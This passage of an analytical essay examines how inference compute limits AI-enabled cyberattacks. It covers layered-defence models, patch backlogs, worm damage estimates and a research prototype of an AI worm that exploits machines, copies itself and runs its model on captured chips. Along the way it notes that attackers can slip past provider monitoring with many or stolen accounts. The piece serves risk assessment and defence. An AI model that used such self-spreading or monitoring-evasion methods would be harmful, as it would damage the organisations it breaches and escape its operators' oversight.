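In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that, for a fixed amount of compute, fewer copies can run if each one needs more. In the example with 1,000 B300 chips, if each run needed 100 times more compute, the number of daily runs would fall from 62,000 (of 100 million tokens each) to 620 (of 10 billion tokens each). Ord adds that one could also think of this as running the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed.

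High inference costs make a stolen model less valuable to anyone who wants to use it on a large scale. The thief avoids training costs but still has to pay for inference, which may be most of the total. Ord likewise argues that open-weight models are less of a bargain if they need huge amounts of compute to perform well.

However, Ord notes that inference scaling may increase the risk from attackers with only a few targets, because more models become good enough for a difficult task if the user can afford to run them for longer. Users can also spend perhaps 1,000 times more compute on a hard problem than on an easy one. An attacker could run many cheap copies to look for promising targets and save the expensive runs for the best ones.

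### How quickly capacity grows

The world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If that rate continued, capacity would double every five and a half months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that raw computing power, measured in simple arithmetic operations, rose only 2.6 times over the same period.

Part of the growth comes from companies adding new chips to those already in use, and most of the rest comes from better chips. Agents depend heavily on how much data a chip can store, how fast it can read from memory and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore uses an index that includes memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.77, so each unit of raw computing power supported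 about 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, much more slowly than in 2023. Software can also increase the number of agents that existing chips support. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that increased a server's output on agent sessions by 141% but raised the typical wait for a reply to begin from 36.5 to 59 seconds. The longer wait may not matter to an attacker whose agents work for days.

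More capacity and cheaper tokens gradually reverse Ord's trade-off. If a task needs 100 times more compute than before, and the attacker's computing capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, the global rate, through more and better chips, the attacker can run the original number of copies again after about three years.

Falling prices could shorten the wait. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. The slower rate would offset a hundredfold increase in cost in about two years, and the faster rate would do so in eight months. These rates already include some of the benefit of better chips, so multiplying them by the growth in capacity would count part of that benefit twice.

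In AISI's tests, prices fell less for a long attack than for shorter tasks. On the long attack, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, for 46% less. V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, performed about as well as it did on the shorter tasks, and was 98% cheaper on those that both models always solved. Prices for long attacks, which matter more for serious harm, may therefore be falling more slowly than prices for short ones.

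Attackers also compete with other users for tokens. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the supply from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. If demand keeps growing faster than supply, the largest models may become more expensive to use for a time, even as smaller models become good enough to replace older large ones.

### Who can get how much

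States with large data centres can run the most copies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip supported 1.4 agents, as the related H200 did, the site could run about a million copies. A government with access to even a tenth of that computing power would probably run short of officials to approve targets before it ran short of chips.

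Few governments are in that position. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Export controls don't stop every shipment, though. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The world's total computing power is also growing fast. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the best current models, or billions running cheaper ones.

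A criminal group can rent eight B300 chips for $816 a day at the retail price and, if it keeps them busy, could complete about 500 runs of 100 million tokens each on V4-Pro. That is little compared with even one successful ransom demand. But V4-Pro is fairly weak at hacking, and stronger open-weight models can be harder to run. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and doesn't fit on a single server of B200 chips. The group also needs someone who can set up the hardware well, or it will get far fewer tokens for its money.

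Customers of a commercial service need no hardware or technical staff and can use closed models that nobody outside the developer can download, but they pay more per token and depend on the provider's permission. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor use, block harmful requests and ban accounts, while the developer of an open-weight model loses that control once people have downloaded it. Providers also ration access when they are short of chips. Anthropic, for instance, has cut customers' quotas at busy times. An attacker can try to get round these limits by opening many accounts, but each extra account gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker.

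Stolen or resold access lets an attacker use a closed model without paying the full price. With stolen accounts, the attacker is limited by each account's spending cap and by how soon someone notices. Epoch AI cites reports that some of Apple's software engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. At AISI's July prices, an account with that allowance could pay for three and a half 100-million-token runs a day on Opus 4.6, and 100 such accounts could pay for about 350. The attacker would be drawing on the same allowance as the accounts' real users, who would probably complain if their tokens ran out early in the day.

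## Does extra compute help attackers more than defenders?

Defenders can buy the same tokens as attackers and use them to search their own software for flaws, watch their networks and write fixes. Cheaper compute helps both sides. Which side gains more depends on how quickly an attacker's chance of success rises with more attempts, and on how much of the defenders' work AI can speed up.

### How layered defences hold up against many attackers

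Most organisations have several layers of protection, such as passwords, firewalls and software that looks for unusual activity. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) calculates how well these layers would withstand huge numbers of AI agents that each try something different.

Suppose an attack must get past *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attack gets past them all with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. If *N* attackers each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is

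$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N$$

This is the repeated-attempts formula, with *p<sup>n</sup>* as the chance of success per attempt. When *L* and *p<sup>n</sup>* are both small, *L* is roughly *N* times *p<sup>n</sup>*, so the number of attacks needed to reach a given chance of success is

$$N \approx \frac{L}{p^n}$$

Each extra defence multiplies the average number of attackers needed for a breach by 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the defence fails. In Lohn's example, each defence fails 43% of the time. Ten of them let through about one attacker in 4,600, so five attackers have a 0.1% chance of a breach. With a million times as many attackers, more than 1,000 would get through on average. But 16 or 17 more defences would bring the chance of any breach back to about 0.1%.

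A better model helps an attacker more than extra copies do here. A model that raised *p* from 43% to 60% would get past all ten defences 28 times as often, so the attacker would need 28 times as many copies of the old model to match it.

### Defenders who detect and attackers who learn

Defences can also work by slowing intruders down until someone notices them. Let λ be the rate at which defenders detect an intruder and τ the time it takes to get past one defence. The chance of passing one defence undetected is *e*<sup>−λτ</sup>, which takes the place of *p*:

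$$L = 1 - (1 - e^{-\lambda\tau n})^N$$

If λτ is 1, an intruder has a 37% chance of getting past each defence. Keeping the chance of a breach below 0.1% then takes 21 defences against a million attacks, and 35 against a trillion.

If both sides work twice as fast, λτ doesn't change. The attackers gain only by fitting in more attempts, which a few extra defences can offset. If only the attackers work twice as fast, λτ halves, and about 28 of the million attacks get past all 21 defences. Lohn points out that defenders can slow attackers down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or limiting the speed of file transfers. Attackers also often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

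Lohn's last version has attackers who learn. Once an attacker beats a defence, it stays broken for that attacker. But the defenders have a chance *d* of noticing each failed attempt, and when they do, they remove the attacker and repair everything. Beating all the defences takes *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* failed attempts on average, so for *N<sub>A</sub>* attackers Lohn uses

$$L = 1 - \left(1 - (1-d)^{n(1-p)/p}\right)^{N_A}$$

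In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, and *p* and *d* are both 5%. An attacker then fails 285 times on average before getting through all 15 defences, and the formula gives a chance of just under 5% that at least one attacker succeeds. Doubling the number of defences would cut that chance to about one in 50 million.

These figures are too optimistic because the formula assumes every attacker has average luck. Among 100,000 attackers, some will break each defence unusually quickly, leaving defenders few chances to notice them. An attacker's true chance of beating one defence before being noticed is *p*/(*p* + *d* − *pd*), or 51%, so about one attacker in 22,000 gets past all 15. On average, four or five of the 100,000 would succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%. Lohn's general conclusion still holds, since 22 defences would bring that chance back below 5%.

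### What the model takes for granted

Real defences often fail together. For example, one stolen administrator password may open several. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) models this with a factor *f*. Once the earlier defences have failed, the next one fails with probability *fp* instead of *p*. If *f* is 1.5 in the example with ten defences and five attackers, the chance of a breach rises from 0.1% to 4%. Making up for a million times more attackers would then take 32 more defences, about twice as many as if the defences failed independently. If *fp* reaches 1, extra defences add no protection. The attackers' attempts may also fail together, as attempts by copies of one model often do, which helps the defenders.

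Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might overhear and fix the weakness. That is reasonable for rival criminals, but less so for copies working for the same attacker. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion shared their discoveries freely. If 100,000 copies pool what they learn, they need about 300 attempts in total to break 15 defences that take 20 attempts each. The defenders would notice about 14 of those attempts. If the defenders repaired every broken defence each time they noticed an attempt, the copies would keep losing their progress, but if they only removed the copy they had caught, the others could carry on from the same point.

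The model leaves out one advantage for defenders. A password change or software fix prompted by one attacker may also shut out others who had found the same weakness.

Some organisations can't afford more layers, and Lohn accepts that each one may cost money, slow systems down or annoy users. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations that lag behind in security. It draws on a finding from *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels.

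A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance *q* of finding any one of them. The average number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

$$100 \times q(1-q)$$

That number is 9 when *q* is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90% and only 1 at 99%. A large software company might spend enough to reach the safe end of this range. If a small company only gets from 10% to 50%, and its attackers do the same, it ends up worse off. The example assumes that the program never changes, but most companies keep adding code, which introduces new flaws.

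### What more money buys on each side

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured how spending affects AI agents' performance in cyber attack and defence. It used 39 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench for attack and the first version of Boss of the SOC (BOTS) for defence. In this version of BOTS, players search a fictional company's logs to answer questions about two security incidents.

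The open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the attack tasks with a limit of $0.80 per attempt, and 86.4% with $2.10. On the defensive questions, it earned 73.0% of the points with a limit of $2.10, and 73.9% with $4.20. The true effect of that doubling could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9.

Kassianik and colleagues also estimated what several models would have scored if each attempt had stopped at $0.80. This allows a comparison over the same range of spending:

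| Model | Attack tasks, $0.80 to $2.10 | Defensive questions, $0.80 to $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.4% | 73.0% to 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack, and Opus 4.8 did the opposite. Each gained less on the side where it already scored above 90% and had little room to improve. DeepSeek v4 Flash was the only model that had plenty of room to improve on defence but did not. The evidence that extra spending improves attack more than defence therefore comes mostly from one model.

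Extra spending could still plausibly help attackers more than defenders. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that on attack tasks, it lets an agent explore more and gives it more chances to recover from a false start, while on defensive questions, it often pays for further searches after the agent has already overlooked the important evidence.

BOTS has been public since 2017, so models may remember some of the answers. Given only the questions and no logs to search, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. A remembered answer costs almost nothing, so memory could make extra spending look less useful than it would be in a new investigation. A message limit also cut short 14 of DeepSeek v4 Flash's 93 attempts at the $4.20 cap, compared with 8 at $2.10, which may have hidden part of the gain from the higher cap. Cybench is also public, and its tasks have no defenders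 who could notice the agent.

The biggest limitation is that BOTS covers only one part of defence, working out what happened after an attack. A defender who searches software for flaws does the same work as an attacker, so should benefit from extra compute in much the same way.

### Agents on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, pitted AI agents against each other in 23 matches of 15 minutes. Each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponents' identical machine. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. With two teams per match, there were 46 results:

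| Result | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponents' machine | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Also kept the opponents out | 15.2% |

Defending agents patched flaws clearly more often than attacking agents broke in, but this advantage disappeared when the defenders also had to keep their services running. On both of the stricter measures, chance could explain the difference from the attackers' 28.3%. Defending agents often broke a service by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. A company can't count such a patch as a success, while an attacker rarely has to worry about breaking a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in critical sectors, where defenders need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it and attackers don't.

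The contest favoured the defenders in some ways. They started with full access to their machines, while the attackers had only an address, and 15 minutes is short for an attack with several stages. The contest didn't vary the agents' budgets, so it can't show which side would gain more from extra compute.

More recent agents seem to defend better. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that defending agents cut attackers' success rates to between 0% and 55% in an experiment, depending on the set-up. A small model that a company could run on its own hardware did as well as a leading one. If that result holds in other settings, organisations with little money could get much of the benefit of AI defence.

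### Finding the flaws first

Defenders have an advantage when they search for flaws, because they can start before an attack and already have the source code. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's two-week search of a test copy of its own research platform. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding this route cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

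Staff time was a larger cost. Asking a model to read the source code took the least effort to set up but the most human time overall, because experienced engineers had to separate the serious reports from the rest. One commercial alerting system did not detect the agents' break-ins, although a more advanced system did. AISI expects larger token budgets to uncover more problems.

Software makers can search on a much larger scale. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. A search like this, or OpenAI's $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel, can protect everyone who installs the fixes, so the cost per user is tiny.

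In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) concludes that security may depend mainly on spending. Breunig argues, in a passage that Willison quotes, that defenders must use more tokens looking for ways in than attackers will. The programmer antirez replies that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter more than extra hardware. When he tried weak models on a subtle flaw in OpenBSD, they guessed at familiar kinds of bug without working out how two problems combined to cause the flaw.

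Both are partly right, because extra tokens help only if the model can find the flaw. A head start with a better model may therefore help defenders more than a larger budget. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before other customers, and that by August it had added the stronger Mythos 5 to its security product. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for the security of open-source software.

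### Why repair falls behind discovery

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. These figures from Anthropic cover the flaws its models have found in open-source software:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

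Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. The share of reported flaws that were fixed rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unfixed flaws tripled.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use Anthropic's models on their own software, and the fixes they make quietly don't appear in these figures. Some reports also need no security fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 findings were not vulnerabilities.

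Maintainers have to read and assess even the reports that turn out to be wrong. Stenberg (2026), who maintains curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours or days to assess, and that the better ones take longer. Writing the fix is usually quick by comparison. Reports are easy to generate and rarely include a fix, so a person who uses AI to find a flaw can leave most of the work to the maintainer.

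AI can write fixes, but people still have to check them, because a bad patch can leave the flaw open or break something else. Half of the AI-written patches in one study didn't work, according to *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), an interview with a co-author of the study. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, and that a run of outages at large organisations in November raised suspicions that hurried patching had caused them.

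Queueing theory explains why a backlog can grow so suddenly. Suppose confirmed flaws arrive at random at an average rate of γ a week, and a team can fix μ a week. In a standard model of a queue, the average time from a flaw's arrival to its repair is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \gamma}$$

weeks. A team that can fix ten flaws a week takes half a week on average if eight arrive, and two weeks if 9.5 arrive. If ten or more arrive each week, the queue never stops growing. A modest increase in discovery can therefore overwhelm a team that was coping well.

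*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) adds attackers to this queue. While a flaw remains open, each attacker who exploits it may attract others. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the defenders' rate of finding flaws and their spare repair capacity, μ − γ, both exceed the rate at which the group of attackers grows. In one numerical example, AI speeds up both sides by the same factor, and the average still becomes infinite because the defenders' discovery of flaws falls behind the attackers' growth, even though patching keeps up.

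Publishing a fix can also endanger people who haven't installed it, because it shows attackers where to look. Anthropic attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first victim's systems in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

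Attackers seem to have used few of the flaws found through Anthropic's programme so far. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to the company. But people outside the programme are finding some of the same flaws, so attackers probably can too. VulnCheck counted 1,670 findings marked as duplicates in November, up from two in September.

### What a general cap on inference would do

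A government that limited everyone's use of inference compute would also limit defenders' searches for flaws. In the example of a program with 100 flaws, if a cap cut both sides' chance of finding each flaw from 90% to 50%, the number known only to the attacker would rise from 9 to 25. If the attacker evaded the cap by using stolen accounts or private hardware, the number would rise to 45. A cap that cut both sides' chance from 50% to 10% would help, lowering the number from 25 to 9, but the companies that make the most important software are the least likely to have chances that low.

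The effect of a general compute cap on defenders would depend on their work. Where maintainers already have thousands of unread reports, finding fewer new flaws would delay few repairs. Investigators might also lose little, if DeepSeek v4 Flash's results on BOTS are typical. But maintainers with a backlog also have reason to use more compute to check reports and test patches, and the cap would restrict that too.

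Safeguards that look at what a user is doing can be more selective. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at attack tasks, but refusals affected only 5 of its 93 attempts at defensive questions. Defensive work is harder to distinguish from an attack when a defender needs a model to attack their own software. One solution is to check who the user is. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the attack tasks rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although other changes between the two runs may have contributed. A cap could also exempt verified defenders, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software might struggle to qualify.

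## When does damage stop depending on the attacker's compute?

WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the costliest cyberattacks on record, used no language models. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. In May 2017, WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours and encrypted their files. Six weeks later, NotPetya infected about 670,000 computers and left their data unrecoverable. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

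In the harm formula, the number of targets depends on the attacker's tokens. This isn't true of worms, because a worm spreads to each new victim without using more of the attacker's tokens. The number of victims instead depends on how many machines have the flaw and how long the worm spreads before somebody stops it.

### Malware that copies itself

WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours until a security researcher found an off switch in its code. Six more hours at that rate would have brought the total to about 8 million computers without any more work by the attackers. The real number would probably have been lower, since defenders would have disconnected machines and fewer new ones would have been left to infect.

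Effort also poorly predicts how many computers different worms infect. ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000, took an estimated two person-weeks to write and infected some 50 million computers. Russian state hackers worked on NotPetya for about six months, and it infected barely 1% as many. This was partly because they meant to confine the damage to Ukraine, and partly because email filters and regular software updates had made worms much harder to spread. Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version of either 2017 worm, with modest changes to its code, could have done around $100 billion of damage.

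All these damage figures are rough. The one for NotPetya comes mainly from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion of lost revenue further down their supply chains. That total may be too high, because rival firms may have gained some of the lost revenue, but it also leaves out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP, gives only $2.6 billion. The objection to the formula would stand even if the true figure were a tenth of the estimate.

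### Reusing a finished exploit

WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had built by 2012. Its analysts reportedly took nearly a year, which Halstead and Righetti estimate would have cost between $100,000 and $1 million. The agency used EternalBlue in secret for at least five years. A hacking group stole the exploit and published it in April 2017, and within eleven weeks North Korea had used it in WannaCry and Russia in NotPetya. Even at the higher estimate, the two worms did about $11,000 of damage for every dollar spent developing the exploit, and the attackers hadn't paid for its development.

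For an attack like this, the formula needs a different shape:

$$H = q(S) \times M \times D$$

Here *q(S)* is the chance that *S* tokens produce a usable exploit, *M* is the number of machines the malware reaches and *D* is the average damage to each. Extra tokens raise only *q*, which can't exceed 1. If someone else has already published the exploit, *q* is 1 even for an attacker with no tokens. Compute used to develop an exploit can also lead to damage years later, as the NSA's work on EternalBlue did.

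Anyone could download the EternalBlue exploit, but in the months before most people had patched their machines, only states turned it into highly damaging worms. Halstead and Righetti infer that turning an exploit into such a worm was also beyond most lone hackers. A model that can write exploits would probably help with that work too.

### GovAI's estimate of the risk from AI

Halstead and Righetti asked how much AI would add to the risk from worms that destroy or encrypt data. They think the main obstacle for attackers is a shortage of "elite exploits", which work against more than 10 million systems, need no action by the victim, and let the attacker run any code remotely with administrator privileges.

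Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, they estimate the chance *c<sub>i</sub>* that its members could build such a worm within a year, and the chance *w<sub>i</sub>* that at least one of them would be willing to release it. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - c_i w_i)$$

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all five classes are multiplied together. The expected damage from the first attack is *P* times the damage from one worm, which is estimated at between $1 billion and $150 billion.

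At present, few attackers are both able to write an elite exploit and willing to release a destructive worm. The most capable states have a 95% chance of being able to write the exploit, but only a 1% to 5% chance per year of being willing to release the worm. Among the 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled professional hackers, at least one would very probably be willing, but almost none could write the exploit.

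In the study's scenario, AI lets 25% of these hackers write an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. Based on the model's figures, this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The table gives the median answers for 2026.

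| Estimate | Group | No further AI progress | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The respondents' estimates of how much damage would increase are more credible than their estimates of total damage. Worms of this kind have done about $1 billion of damage a year on average since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find the respondents' much higher starting figures implausible. Only 21 people took part in this round, eight of them experts. The scenario assumes that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards, and the risk model leaves out any benefit to defenders.

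The model also treats everyone in a class as equally able, which probably understates the risk. Suppose there is an 85% chance that at least one moderately skilled hacker is willing to release a worm. With *c* at 25%, the model gives a 21% chance of an attack from this class. If instead a random quarter of the hackers were able, the chance that at least one was both able and willing would be 38%.

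The model has no term for the attacker's compute. The risk grows with the number of people who can use a capable enough AI model, because a single success by any of them is enough. The respondents typically expected the scenario around 2030 or later, but they answered in 2025, when AI models were still poor at writing exploits, and that forecast now looks too late. Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that a freely downloadable model as good as Claude Mythos Preview would be enough, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched the newer Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests. Those tests don't measure what a moderately skilled hacker could do with Kimi K3.1 Pro in three months.

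### A worm that uses its victims' chips

If a worm does use a language model, the attacker could avoid paying for tokens by running the model on the machines the worm captures. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype released on an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and smart devices. The prototype used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

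The experiment ran 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of individual attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, but other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed. A fairly weak model therefore spread to most of the network through repeated attempts, which would cost the attacker nothing if they ran on the victims' chips.

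In these 15 runs, however, they didn't. To save hardware, Guan and colleagues ran the model on a separate pool of 30 chips that all the runs shared. They tested captured chips in another experiment, in which the worm started with administrator access to a machine that had a suitable chip. It got the model running there and launched a copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts. No run combined this step with a week of spreading.

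The network was also easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could be reached from every other machine, and there was no antivirus software or security monitoring. But the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and a real attacker would want one.

Whether stolen chips free an attacker from the compute budget depends on how fast the worm finds more of them. Let *R* be the average number of further suitable chips that the worm captures using one chip before it loses that chip. If the attacker's own chips supply *S*<sub>0</sub> tokens and *R* is below 1, the total is

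$$S = S_0(1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{S_0}{1-R}$$

If *R* is 0.5, theft doubles the attacker's compute, and the damage still depends on how much the attacker started with. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, so the worm grows until it runs out of machines or defenders stop it, and the damage hardly depends on the attacker's starting compute.

The experiment allows a rough estimate of *R*. It used 30 chips for 15 runs, or two per run, so each chip let the worm infect about ten machines in a week. Five of the 33 machines represented machines with suitable chips, and the worm could set up its model on such a machine 69% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives an *R* of about 1 if the worm keeps each chip for a week. So even on this undefended network, the worm would only just have sustained itself.

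Most real networks have far fewer such chips. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips over four years, most of them with enough memory. The world has roughly 2 billion computers, so at most about 1% of them could have one, and many of the chips sit together in large data centres. If 1% of machines had suitable chips, *R* would be about 0.07, and stolen chips would add less than 8% to the attacker's compute. The worm would have to keep each chip for 14 weeks to sustain itself.

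This protection is likely to weaken as small models improve. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model is useful for other tasks, but a worm that could run on an ordinary laptop would have plenty of machines to run on.

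### Why patching brings compute back

A worm with a fixed exploit works only until people patch the flaw. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry struck, and the worm spread through machines whose owners hadn't installed it. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took about 100 days to install a patch. For widely used software today, Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of patches are in place within two weeks to three months. Once the flaw is patched, the attacker needs another exploit, and compute affects how soon they find one.

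Elite exploits were rare until recently. In a preliminary count made with the help of an AI model, Halstead and Righetti found about one a year in known attacks from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. Exploits have also become harder to build, since attackers now typically need to chain three or four together to do what EternalBlue did alone. Over several years, the total damage from worms could therefore rise with the compute attackers use to search for exploits, even though the damage from any single worm does not.

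A worm that reasons about each target is harder to stop with a patch. Guan and colleagues included three machines in their test with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Using published information about these flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

But a worm of this kind needs hundreds of model calls for every target. One took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, while WannaCry infected 230,000 machines in seven hours. The AI worm's infections rose in roughly a straight line at first, as expected when compute is fixed. An attacker can therefore choose a worm that needs almost no compute but spreads only until people patch the flaw, or one that survives patching but uses tokens on every victim. Faster chips and better models will narrow this gap.

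### One target that matters more than the rest

The formula uses the average damage per success, *D*, but some victims matter far more than others. NotPetya got into the shipping company Maersk because a single computer in its Ukrainian office had a local accounting program installed. The worm nearly wiped all of the company's data, but one crucial backup survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline.

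Suppose there are 1,000 organisations, and a breach would cost $10 billion at one of them and $100,000 at each of the others. The average is about $10.1 million, so a campaign that breaches 50 of them at random has an expected harm of about $505 million. But 95% of such campaigns would miss the $10 billion organisation and do only $5 million of damage. The formula is right on average, but the size of a campaign is a poor predictor of the damage it will do.

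An attacker who knows which organisation matters will target only that one, so more tokens help only as long as they raise the chance of success against it. Lohn's model of layered defence implies that if the target has many layers, a better AI model may help much more than extra agent copies.

For some targets, compute would be a small part of the cost of an attack. Stuxnet, the worm with which the United States and Israel damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, cost an estimated $3 million to $20 million to write. According to figures that Halstead and Righetti collected, the whole operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion, because it also required spies on the ground and mock centrifuges for testing. If writing the worm had cost nothing, the operation would have been at most 2% cheaper. The economic damage was fairly small. Stuxnet mattered because it may have delayed Iran's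 nuclear programme by several months, which a formula that measures damage in dollars doesn't capture.

### Which harms follow deployment scale

Some harms need so little compute that attackers are unlikely to run short of it. Puri simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. Ten V100s, which are old Nvidia chips, would supply more compute than the highest estimate for any of these campaigns, and cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Nobody has fully proved that models small enough for this hardware can carry out such campaigns successfully. If they can, a hundred times more compute would probably not do a hundred times more harm, because the number of people who believe the deception would limit the harm.

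| Kind of harm | Does deployment scale predict the damage? |
|---|---|
| Separate break-ins at many organisations | Yes, until the attacker runs out of worthwhile targets |
| A long attack on one valuable target | Only while extra tokens still raise the chance of success |
| A worm with a fixed exploit | No, though compute affects how often attackers find a new exploit |
| A worm that runs a model on stolen chips | Yes if *R* is below 1, no if it is above |
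| Mass deception | Hardly, because the campaigns need so little compute |

Deployment scale is therefore a much better guide to how many ordinary organisations attackers will break into than to how bad the worst attack will be. This is a serious limitation because a few attacks can account for most of the losses. It would take 100,000 break-ins causing $100,000 of damage each to match the damage from NotPetya.

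## How would a limit on deployment scale be measured and checked?

To limit how many attacks AI agents can carry out, a government would have to choose a unit for the limit and find someone able to check it. The limit could apply to activity at any one time, such as the number of copies running or the calculations they do each second, or to total use, such as the tokens a customer uses in a day or the hours of chip time they rent.

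Whether the limit applies to the rate or the total matters because an attacker can get around a limit on the rate by running fewer copies for longer, though that gives defenders more time to notice the attack. A limit on the total restricts how much work the attacker can do, but the attacker could still do it all in an hour.

### Six possible units

| Unit | Who could observe it? | Does it keep its meaning as AI improves? | Does it separate attacks from ordinary work? |
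|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | Whoever runs the agent software; the model's provider can estimate it | No, because each copy can do more | No |
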